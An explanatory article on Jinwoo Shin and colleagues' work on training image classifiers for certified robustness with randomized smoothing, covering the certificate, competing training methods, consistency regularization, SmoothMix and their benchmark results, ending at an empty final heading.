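# Jinwoo Shin's work on certified robustness with randomized smoothing

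## Randomized smoothing and how networks were trained for it before June 2020

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers with a guarantee. For each image, it gives a distance, and no change to the pixels smaller than that distance can alter the classifier's label. The method uses an ordinary neural network, and the size of the guaranteed distance depends heavily on how that network was trained. Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), proposed one way to train it in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020). *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021), by a team of six that included Shin, proposed another. Both papers build on a 2019 certificate and four earlier training methods.

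### Adversarial examples and the case for proof

A network that labels photographs accurately can mislabel an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. An attacker makes this copy, called an adversarial example, by computing a small change to the pixels that pushes the network toward a wrong label. Work on randomized smoothing mostly measures the change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by all 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixel values by 8 levels each.

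The most successful practical defense is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. But testing a network against attacks shows only that those attacks failed, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attackers later broke most published heuristic defenses. A proof of robustness covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from future attacks. However, the exact verification methods of the time had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations, and no certified defense other than smoothing had proved feasible on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

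### The certificate

Smoothing does not require analyzing the network. The base classifier f is the trained network, which labels a single noisy image. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes a pixel by half the full brightness range, far more than the adversarial perturbations at issue. One way to picture the method is that the noise drowns out the adversarial change.

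Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first guarantee of this kind, using mathematics developed for protecting personal data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible one. Let p be the probability that f returns the top label under noise. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within the radius

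R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. (A longer form of the theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up label. The short form replaces that probability with its upper limit, 1 − p, and so never gives a larger radius.)

The proof considers the worst case for a fixed perturbation δ. The noisy copies of the image form a cloud centered on it, and adding δ shifts the whole cloud. All that is known about f is that it gives the top label on a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues use a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing to show that, among all classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For a share p of the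 cloud to lie on the near side, this plane must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. After the shift, the top label has a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until the center of the cloud reaches the plane. Every other classifier with the same p gives the top label at least as high a probability.

At σ = 0.5, a top-label probability of 0.6 gives a radius of about 0.13, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about as much radius as the step from 0.6 to 0.9, so a large radius requires the network to predict the same label for nearly all noisy copies of the image. Raising σ increases the radius proportionally for a given top-label probability, but the extra noise also obscures more of the image, which lowers that probability. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured a clean accuracy (the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed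 images) of 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

The bound is tight in that one cannot prove a radius larger than R from the vote probabilities at a single point. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would let the smoothed label change. A particular network may still be robust well past R. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed label never changes anywhere, but the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

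### CERTIFY and its largest radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, handles one image as follows:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
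4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a label may win the first batch partly by luck, and reusing that batch would then tend to overestimate the label's probability. The chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier is not constant is at most α = 0.001. The confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.14 instead of 1.16. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, at 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies.

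Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. In the best case, all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, this happens with probability p^100,000, and the lower bound is the value of p at which that probability equals 0.001. This gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81. CERTIFY therefore cannot return a radius above about 3.81σ, however robust the classifier, which is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.91 at σ = 0.5 and 3.81 at σ = 1.0. Using a million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. This limit is why the curve for each noise level in the published graphs slopes down gently and then drops straight to zero.

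Those graphs plot certified accuracy, which at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius larger than r. At radius 0, it is the clean accuracy. Curves for two training methods often cross, which makes it hard to say which method is better. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) therefore added a single number in *MACER*, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with every misclassified image counted as zero, and it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. Later researchers criticized this metric.

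### Four ways to train the base classifier

The theorem holds for any network, but it gives an ordinary one almost no certified radius. Gaussian noise almost always moves an image with thousands of pixel values far from the original, so the noisy copies are unfamiliar to a network trained only on clean photographs, and its votes are erratic. Training the network to increase the certified radius is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because the radius is computed from a count of votes. Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A count of votes has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights almost always leaves every vote the same. In theory the exact probability p does vary smoothly with the weights, as Zhai and colleagues note, but an estimate of p from sampled votes does not.

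Gaussian training, the baseline of Cohen and colleagues, adds noise of level σ to each training image and minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. As the network gets better at labeling noisy images, p rises, and so does the radius. Gaussian training takes little more computation than ordinary training. Its drawback is that the loss includes neither the vote nor the radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius would do better.

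*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Because the vote has no gradient, SmoothAdv replaces it during training with an average of the network's soft predictions over several noisy copies of the image. A soft prediction F is the vector of class probabilities that the network outputs before it picks a label. For each training image, SmoothAdv searches within an ℓ2 distance ε for the point where this average gives the correct label the lowest probability, then trains the network on noisy copies of that point with the correct label. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that maximize the average of the losses on the noisy copies and found them ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead maximize the loss of the average prediction, which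 attacks the smoothed classifier itself. Adversarial training improves the network, but the final guarantee still comes from CERTIFY and the hard vote.

Salman and colleagues' method raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. But a ten-step search with eight noisy copies requires eighty forward and backward passes through the network before each weight update. The method also has several settings to tune, including ε, the number of steps and the number of noisy copies. Salman and colleagues released hundreds of trained models from their search over these settings. Clean accuracy often falls too, because a larger ε improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers it at small ones.

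MACER uses no attack and puts the radius directly into the loss. Zhai and colleagues replace the vote probabilities in the certificate with the averaged soft predictions, which gives a "soft" radius with a usable gradient. The loss adds the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction to a penalty on any soft radius that falls short of a target. The penalty applies only to images that the averaged prediction classifies correctly. Once an image reaches the target, its penalty is zero and contributes no gradient. Without the target, training would be unstable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

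Soft averages and votes can differ widely. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy, that label wins every vote, but its average probability is only 0.55. Zhai and colleagues narrow the gap by sharpening the soft predictions, multiplying the network's raw scores by 16 before converting them to probabilities. They also average over 16 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10, which takes a lot of memory. In their own tests at σ = 0.25, MACER took 504 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, and SmoothAdv took 1,990. They ran MACER for 440 passes and SmoothAdv for 150, so MACER's advantage in total time was proportionally smaller, at 62 hours against 83.

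They also reported a higher ACR than SmoothAdv's at that noise level, 0.556 against 0.538. Jeong and Shin found that the MACER code evaluated only 500 consecutive test images by default. On all 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, the ranking reversed, with the released MACER model scoring 0.531 and the best SmoothAdv model 0.544. SmoothAdv also led at the two higher noise levels.

Stability training, which Li and colleagues adapted to smoothing, requires the least computation of the three alternatives to Gaussian training. Its loss has one term for the correct label on the clean image and a second for the cross-entropy between the soft predictions on the clean image and on a noisy copy, which is small when the two agree. The loss requires no attack and no estimate of the smoothed classifier, so the extra computation is little more than processing one noisy copy per image. The drawback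 is that the network has to do well on clean images, which it almost never receives when used in the smoothed classifier, and also give the same predictions on noisy ones.

Reports on how well stability training works conflict. Li and colleagues maintain that it generally beats Gaussian training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two on the same 110-layer network and found that stability training lowered clean accuracy by about 3% but raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13%. Jeong and Shin tried five weights for the stability term at each noise level, and even the best weight always gave a slightly lower ACR than Gaussian training. They followed the learning-rate schedule of Cohen and colleagues, while Carmon and colleagues used a different one, so the benefit may depend on details of the training setup that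 neither comparison isolates.

Jeong and Shin wanted a training method that needed less computation, and they also measured how much computation three of these methods needed on the same graphics card. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Training time | Peak memory | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 4.6 hours | 2.9 GB | 0.525 | 65.7% | 22.0% |
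| Stability training | not reported | not reported | 0.521 | 60.6% | 23.9% |
| MACER | 14.1 hours | 9.4 GB | 0.691 | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 23.1 hours | 3.0 GB | 0.717 | 53.1% | 37.2% |

MACER keeps nearly all the clean accuracy of Gaussian training, while SmoothAdv achieves larger radii but loses more than twelve percentage points of clean accuracy. The 23.1 hours also cover only the final run, which used settings Salman and colleagues had already found in a long search. With one fixed configuration for all noise levels, SmoothAdv's ACR at σ = 0.5 was 0.689, about the same as MACER's.

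## 2020: Training for consistent predictions under noise

Consistency regularization adds a penalty to Gaussian training. The penalty grows when the network's soft predictions for the same image change with the noise. Jeong developed the method as Shin's doctoral student at KAIST. Similar penalties were already popular in semi-supervised learning, where many training images have no labels, and Jeong and Shin connected the idea to the certified radius.

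### From the certificate to a loss

The derivation starts from a target radius ε. An image counts as an error unless the smoothed classifier labels it correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Jeong and Shin divide these errors, as Zhai and colleagues did for MACER, into natural errors, which the classifier mislabels, and robust errors, which it labels correctly but with a radius below ε. The usual cross-entropy loss already reduces natural errors, so the new term only has to reduce robust ones.

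The number of robust errors depends on the vote, which gives training no usable gradient. Jeong and Shin therefore bound it by a larger number that is easier to reason about. They drop the condition that the label be correct and count every image whose radius falls short of ε. Because the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), it falls short exactly when

p < Φ(ε/σ).

At σ = 0.5 and a target radius of 0.5, the threshold is Φ(1), or about 84%, so an image counts as an error if fewer than 84% of its noisy copies receive the winning label. For a target radius of 1.0, the threshold rises to about 98%.

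If the network gives exactly the same soft prediction for every noisy copy of an image, every copy receives the same label, p equals 1, and the radius exceeds any target. Training for constant predictions therefore works toward zero robust error without approximating the vote. It also removes ε from the method, whereas SmoothAdv needs an attack distance and MACER needs a target radius.

The penalty that Jeong and Shin add to the Gaussian training loss is

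λ·E[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x+δ))] + η·H(F̂(x)).

Here F(x+δ) is the soft prediction for image x with noise δ, F̂(x) is the mean soft prediction over the noise, and E denotes an average over the noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ F̂ₖ·log(F̂ₖ/Fₖ) over classes k, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. H is the entropy, −Σ F̂ₖ·log F̂ₖ, which is zero when the mean prediction puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads it evenly. The weights λ and η set the strength of the two terms. Jeong and Shin found that λ matters more, so they fixed η at 0.5 in nearly all experiments and varied λ.

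Training approximates the exact averages by averaging over a few noisy copies. At least two copies are necessary, because the mean of a single prediction is the prediction itself, so the divergence would always be zero. Jeong and Shin use two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using eight copies raised the ACR at σ = 1.0 only from 1.740 to 1.762.

For example, if a two-class network outputs (0.9, 0.1) for one noisy copy and (0.5, 0.5) for the other, the mean is (0.7, 0.3). The divergence is 0.154 for the first copy and 0.082 for the second. Their average is 0.118, which contributes 1.18 to the penalty at λ = 10. The entropy of the mean is 0.611, which contributes 0.31 at η = 0.5, so the total penalty is about 1.5. If the first class is correct, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.40, so the penalty makes up most of the loss.

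If the network had output (0.7, 0.3) for both copies, the divergence would be zero and the penalty would fall to 0.31. Both copies would also count as clear votes for the first class, although the network would be less confident about the first copy than before. Jeong and Shin consider this freedom to be less confident the essential difference from SmoothAdv and MACER. The soft averages in those methods favor networks with confidence close to 1, but the certificate requires only that the votes agree.

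To illustrate the difference, Jeong and Shin added noise to one MNIST test image 10,000 times and measured how far the log-probability of the correct digit exceeded that of the most likely incorrect digit. Consistency regularization produced smaller but more uniform gaps than the other methods, while the gaps under MACER reached the hundreds. One reviewer objected that robustness depends only on distance in the input, not on gaps in the network's output. The objection is weaker for a smoothed classifier, because the certificate converts the share of correctly labeled noisy copies into an input distance. Still, a single image is weak evidence of how the methods differ in general.

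### Gaps in the argument

Constant soft predictions are sufficient but not necessary for a large radius. Suppose the two noisy copies receive (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Both vote for the first class, yet the penalty at the same weights is about 1.0. If they instead receive (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the vote is split, but the penalty is only 0.4. Adding the cross-entropy for the correct first class gives totals of about 1.3 and 1.1, so the loss can be lower for predictions with a worse vote.

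Another reviewer raised this problem and asked Jeong and Shin to state the gap between the bound, which depends only on votes, and a loss that can differ between networks with identical votes. The reviewer had read an earlier draft, in which a single weight λ multiplied both terms, so the penalty was λ times the cross-entropy between the mean prediction and each noisy one. Raising λ in that version also pushed the network harder toward confident predictions. The draft's results differ from the published ones. For Gaussian training plus consistency at σ = 0.5, its best ACR was 0.737, compared with 0.720 in the published version.

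Jeong and Shin answer in the published paper that the loss is calibrated, meaning that any network that minimizes it also minimizes the share of noisy copies that vote against the winning label. This guarantee applies at the minimum, which a real network doesn't reach. Zhai and colleagues had set a stricter condition for MACER, that each part of the loss be an upper bound on the error it replaces, so that a low loss implies a low error. Jeong and Shin don't prove such a bound for their penalty. The reviewer was mostly satisfied with the reply, but the experiments support the method better than the derivation does.

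The bound also ignores whether the winning label is right. Only the cross-entropy term pulls the network toward correct labels, and a large enough λ overwhelms it. Jeong and Shin measured the effect on MNIST at σ = 1.0:

| λ | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 | Certified accuracy at radius 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.619 | 96.3% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 1.740 | 95.0% | 41.9% | 0.6% |
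| 20 | 1.720 | 93.0% | 42.1% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 1.226 | 73.2% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 0.846 | 44.9% | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 0.456 | 15.2% | 11.8% | 9.3% |

Up to λ = 20, the network loses a little clean accuracy and gains larger radii. At λ = 50, its clean accuracy has collapsed to not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, but more than half of the images it still labels correctly have a radius above 3.5, close to the maximum of 3.81 that CERTIFY can return. A classifier that returned the same digit for every input would behave similarly. Jeong and Shin regard this extreme as a desirable property in a term meant to trade accuracy for robustness. The ACR falls sharply at λ = 50, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that even a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily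 large ACR if certification uses enough samples.

The entropy term is meant to rule out another useless solution, in which the network assigns equal probability to every class and so makes the divergence zero. When Jeong and Shin left the term out, large values of λ often pushed predictions too close to uniform. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, however, removing it lowered the ACR only slightly, from 1.740 to 1.729 at λ = 5 and from 1.720 to 1.713 at λ = 20. At λ = 50, the network trained without the term kept a clean accuracy of 93.4% and an ACR of 1.707, while the full loss gave the near-chance result in the table. The entropy term thus seems to contribute to the collapse, possibly because it rewards confident predictions, and a network can satisfy both terms of the penalty by making the same confident prediction for every image.

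Stability training failed at much lower regularization weights than consistency regularization did. On CIFAR-10, weights of 5 or more reduced the accuracy of stability training to between 10% and 11% at every noise level, while consistency regularization worked well at λ = 10, and also at λ = 20 when σ = 0.25.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Jeong and Shin trained the same 110-layer network as Cohen and colleagues for 150 passes through the data and certified it with CERTIFY at the noise level used in training. They added the penalty both to Gaussian training and to the best SmoothAdv configuration that Salman and colleagues found for each noise level. The table shows the λ with the highest ACR for each combination.

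| σ | Method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian training | 0.424 | 76.6% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | Gaussian + consistency (λ = 20) | 0.552 | 75.8% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv, best settings | 0.544 | 73.4% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv + consistency (λ = 2) | 0.548 | 72.9% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
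| 0.25 | MACER | 0.531 | 79.5% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | Gaussian training | 0.525 | 65.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | Gaussian + consistency (λ = 10) | 0.720 | 64.3% | 43.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv, best settings | 0.717 | 53.1% | 41.0% | 29.1% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv + consistency (λ = 1) | 0.726 | 52.3% | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| 0.5 | MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 42.3% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | Gaussian training | 0.542 | 47.2% | 27.8% | 14.0% |
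| 1.0 | Gaussian + consistency (λ = 10) | 0.756 | 46.3% | 34.3% | 22.9% |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv, best settings | 0.785 | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.1% |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv + consistency (λ = 1) | 0.816 | 41.7% | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| 1.0 | MACER | 0.744 | 41.4% | 32.3% | 23.4% |

Compared with Gaussian training, the penalty raised the ACR by 30% to 39% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Milder settings raised clean accuracy at two of the noise levels. With λ = 10 at σ = 0.25, it rose from 76.6% to 77.8%, and the ACR still reached 0.544. With λ = 5 at σ = 1.0, it rose from 47.2% to 48.1%.

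At σ = 0.5, the model trained with Gaussian noise and consistency has almost the same ACR as the best SmoothAdv model, so the choice between them depends on the size of the perturbations a user is worried about. The consistency model labels 11 percentage points more of the unperturbed images correctly and stays ahead up to radius 0.75. SmoothAdv is ahead from radius 1.0 onward, and at 1.75 it certifies 24.0% of images, compared with 16.1% for the consistency model.

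Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv at σ = 1.0 raised ACR from 0.785 to 0.816, the highest in the comparison. Clean accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.7%, and certified accuracy was lower at every reported radius up to 1.0 but higher from 1.25 onward. The largest improvement was at 2.25, the largest reported radius, where certified accuracy rose from 14.9% to 17.3%.

The saving in computation is easier to interpret. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training with consistency took 8.7 hours, compared with 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. It took nearly twice as long as plain Gaussian training, as expected with two noisy copies to process instead of one, but used no more memory. If η stays fixed, the method adds two settings, λ and the number of noisy copies, and the second hardly needs tuning.

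All the CIFAR-10 figures come from single training runs. Jeong and Shin repeated only the MNIST experiments, with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the ACR for models trained with consistency was at most 0.002. Variation on CIFAR-10 may be larger, so the difference between 0.720 and 0.717 is too small to rank the two methods. The improvements of 0.13 to 0.21 over Gaussian training are far too large for such variation to explain.

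### Where other methods did better

On ImageNet, consistency regularization outperformed Gaussian training but not SmoothAdv. Jeong and Shin trained a 50-layer network and certified 500 test images. At σ = 0.5, the ACRs were 0.733 for Gaussian training, 0.822 with consistency and 0.825 for SmoothAdv. At σ = 1.0, they were 0.875, 0.982 and 1.040. Jeong and Shin say their method achieves results comparable to SmoothAdv's with a single fixed setting, λ = 5, though they also lowered η from 0.5 to 0.1 at σ = 1.0.

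The advantage in training time may not carry over to ImageNet either. Jeong and Shin timed the methods only on CIFAR-10, where the best SmoothAdv models used a ten-step attack. The best SmoothAdv models for ImageNet used a one-step attack and one noisy copy of each image. A one-step attack adds roughly one more pass through the network per image, as does the second noisy copy in consistency regularization.

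SmoothAdv also had a higher ACR than Gaussian training with consistency at all three noise levels on MNIST, by 0.004, 0.030 and 0.039. In its standard configuration, it also had the higher ACR on two smaller networks for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with 0.692 against 0.686 on a 20-layer residual network and 0.671 against 0.661 on a 40-layer DenseNet. The settings that Salman and colleagues had tuned for the 110-layer network did worse on both smaller networks, at 0.682 and 0.659, while Jeong and Shin reused λ = 10 unchanged. Consistency regularization is therefore more practical for someone who changes the network and cannot run a new search for settings, even though it did not have the top score.

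At σ = 0.25, MACER had the highest clean accuracy, 79.5%. The two consistency models reached 77.8% and 75.8%, and even Gaussian training scored lower than MACER. MACER was also slightly ahead at radius 0.25 but fell behind from 0.5 onward.

### The NeurIPS reviews

All four reviewers supported accepting Jeong and Shin's paper, and the meta-review highlights the method's simplicity and strong performance. One reviewer called the method "super natural and elegant" because it requires changing two or three lines of code. That reviewer's only reservation was limited novelty, since the paper mostly follows the framework of Zhai and colleagues with a different loss for the robust errors.

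A second reviewer criticized the reliance on single runs and noted that accuracy on clean and slightly perturbed images was worse than MACER's, which could matter in practice. In the published CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy complaint applies only at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5 the two methods are level on clean accuracy, and at σ = 1.0 the consistency model is almost five points ahead. A third reviewer asked why the ImageNet comparison did not include SmoothAdv combined with consistency, which had produced the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. The published paper has no ImageNet result for that combination.

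## 2021: SmoothMix and overconfidence near the training images

Consistency regularization trains the network on noisy copies of the training image. SmoothMix also trains it on points along the line between the image and an adversarial example. Jeong and colleagues suspected that smoothed classifiers are too confident in wrong labels near the training images, and that this confidence reduces the certified radius.

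### Confident wrong labels nearby

The certificate converts votes into a radius for any label, right or wrong. If a point at distance 1.5 from an image receives the same wrong label on 90% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.5, that label has a certified radius of 0.64 around the point. Because the smoothed classifier gives each point only one label, the correct label's radius around the image can be at most 0.86.

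Jeong and colleagues tested how confidence changes away from the image by attacking CIFAR-10 test images within increasing ℓ2 distances, using a 110-layer network trained at σ = 0.5. They recorded the average share of votes for the correct label and for the top wrong label.

| Attack distance | Correct label | Top wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 66.4% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 47.1% | 37.8% |
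| 2 | 24.3% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 82.0% |

At distance 5, the top wrong label receives a larger share of the votes than the correct label does on clean images. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the correct label's 66.4% average includes images that the classifier mislabels. The average would be higher if it counted the winning label on each clean image, right or wrong.

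Points at distance 5 are also too far from the image to limit its radius in the way described above. Even if such a point had a wrong label with CERTIFY's maximum radius of 1.91, the image's radius could still be as large as 3.09, which is more than CERTIFY can certify. At distance 2 a wrong label could limit the radius, but the average confidence there is only 59.5%. Jeong and colleagues present the link between overconfidence and small radii as a hypothesis. Their main evidence is that training against overconfidence increases the radii.

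### The algorithm

For each training image x, SmoothMix does the following:

1. Draw a few noise samples (two on CIFAR-10) and a mixing ratio t, uniformly between 0 and 0.5.
2. Starting from x, take T steps of length α, each in the direction that most quickly lowers the correct label's probability in the mean soft prediction. The end point is the adversarial example x̃.
3. Move a fraction t of the way from x to x̃ to get the training point, (1 − t)·x + t·x̃.
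4. Give this point the label (1 − t)·F̂(x) + t/C, where F̂(x) is the network's mean soft prediction for the image and C is the number of classes.
5. Add noise to the training point and compute the cross-entropy between the network's soft predictions and the blended label. Multiply this by a weight η and add it to the Gaussian training loss.

The weight η is unrelated to the entropy weight in the 2020 paper. The blending adapts mixup, a technique that trains on mixtures of two different images, with their labels mixed in the same proportion.

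As an example of step 4, suppose the mean soft prediction for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.0125 for each of the other eight classes. With a mixing ratio of 0.4, the label for cat is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Dog stays at 0.1, and each of the other classes rises to 0.0475. If the adversarial example is 4.0 from the image, the network learns this label at a point 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6 from the image.

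Blending with the uniform distribution lowers confidence but never changes which class ranks first. In the example, the network should still rank cat first at a point where it might otherwise have given dog high confidence. The lower confidence doesn't reduce cat's votes as long as cat still ranks first on every noisy copy.

The mixing ratio stops at one half because some adversarial examples of smoothed classifiers look like another class. In one of Jeong and colleagues' illustrations, the attack visibly turned the image into a different object, so a confident new label was reasonable. In another, the attack only removed features of the original class. A uniform label would suit the second image but could harm the classifier if applied to the first. Training only on the half of the line nearer the original image mostly avoids this problem.

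SmoothAdv confines its attack to a fixed distance ε, usually smaller than the distances SmoothMix explores. SmoothMix sets no explicit limit, but its T steps of length α cannot go farther than α·T, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this product limits the attack as ε does. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they set α·T to 8σ. The farthest training point is therefore 4σ from the image, just past CERTIFY's maximum radius of about 3.81σ. They made α·T proportional to σ because this maximum also grows with σ.

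An optional addition, the one-step adversary, replaces the original image in the loss with the point reached after the first attack step and keeps the correct label. This is a form of SmoothAdv that adds little computation, since the attack has already found the point. It increases robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, SmoothMix uses four attack steps with two noisy copies of each image. This takes eight forward and backward passes per image before the weight update, compared with eighty for SmoothAdv. Consistency regularization, the other KAIST method, uses no attack, so it still requires less computation than SmoothMix.

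### Results and the claim to the state of the art

Jeong and colleagues tested SmoothMix with the same networks and certification procedure as the 2020 paper. On CIFAR-10 they fixed η at 5 and compared SmoothMix with a SmoothAdv model trained with a single configuration for all noise levels.

| σ | Method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 |
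|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 0.544 | 73.4% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix + one-step adversary | 0.548 | 74.2% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 0.684 | 65.3% | 41.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | SmoothMix + one-step adversary | 0.737 | 61.8% | 43.3% | 25.7% |
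| 1.0 | SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 0.660 | 50.8% | 33.6% | 19.4% |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix | 0.725 | 47.1% | 32.9% | 21.3% |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix + one-step adversary | 0.773 | 45.1% | 33.8% | 23.4% |

SmoothMix's best ACR at each noise level is the highest in Jeong and colleagues' own comparison, but the evidence for a new state of the art is stronger at some noise levels than at others. At σ = 0.25, SmoothMix and consistency regularization are practically tied on ACR, at 0.553 and 0.552, although SmoothMix's clean accuracy is 1.3 percentage points higher.

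At σ = 0.5, SmoothMix with the one-step adversary has a clearer lead over the published consistency result, with an ACR of 0.737 against 0.720, and the lead comes from large radii. SmoothMix's clean accuracy is 2.5 percentage points lower, but it matches the consistency result at radius 0.75 and certifies 3.7 points more images at radius 1.75. However, the early draft of Jeong and Shin's paper had already reported an ACR of 0.737 at this noise level. Its clean accuracy was lower than SmoothMix's, so SmoothMix still offered a better balance.

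At σ = 1.0, SmoothMix did not exceed the best published ACR. Jeong and Shin had already reported 0.785 for SmoothAdv with tuned settings and 0.816 for SmoothAdv combined with consistency, but the 2021 comparison leaves out both results. It uses a single SmoothAdv configuration, which is simpler but uneven, because SmoothAdv's attack distance stays at 1.0 for every noise level while SmoothMix's maximum distance grows from 2 to 8.

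The one-step adversary also accounts for much of the advantage. Without it, SmoothMix has a lower ACR than consistency regularization at the two higher noise levels, and at σ = 1.0 its ACR is also below MACER's 0.744. Jeong and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 run with the one-step adversary but without the blended labels, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from the new loss and how much from the borrowed attack.

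The evidence for the blended labels is stronger on MNIST. At σ = 1.0, SmoothMix with η = 5 reached an ACR of 1.820 without the one-step adversary and 1.823 with it, compared with 1.779 for SmoothAdv. The standard deviations over five random seeds were at most 0.002, far below this difference. The version with the adversary certified 22.4% of images at radius 2.75, compared with 12.1% for SmoothAdv, but its clean accuracy was 93.3% instead of 95.8%. SmoothMix also led in ACR at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, though only by 0.001 and 0.007. At σ = 0.5, however, adding the one-step adversary to the version with η = 5 lowered the ACR from 1.694 to 1.685.

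For ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues reduced the computation by using one attack step and one noisy copy. They also trained on the one-step adversary with the correct label, but because the step had length 8, they first moved the resulting point back to within distance 1.0 of the image. SmoothMix's ACR was 0.846 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.825 for SmoothAdv, and 1.047 at σ = 1.0, compared with 1.040. The second difference is too small to rank the methods, since both figures come from single training runs and 500 test images. At that noise level, SmoothAdv certified slightly more images at radii 2.0 and 2.5, while SmoothMix certified about ten more at 3.5.

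### Which parts of the method matter

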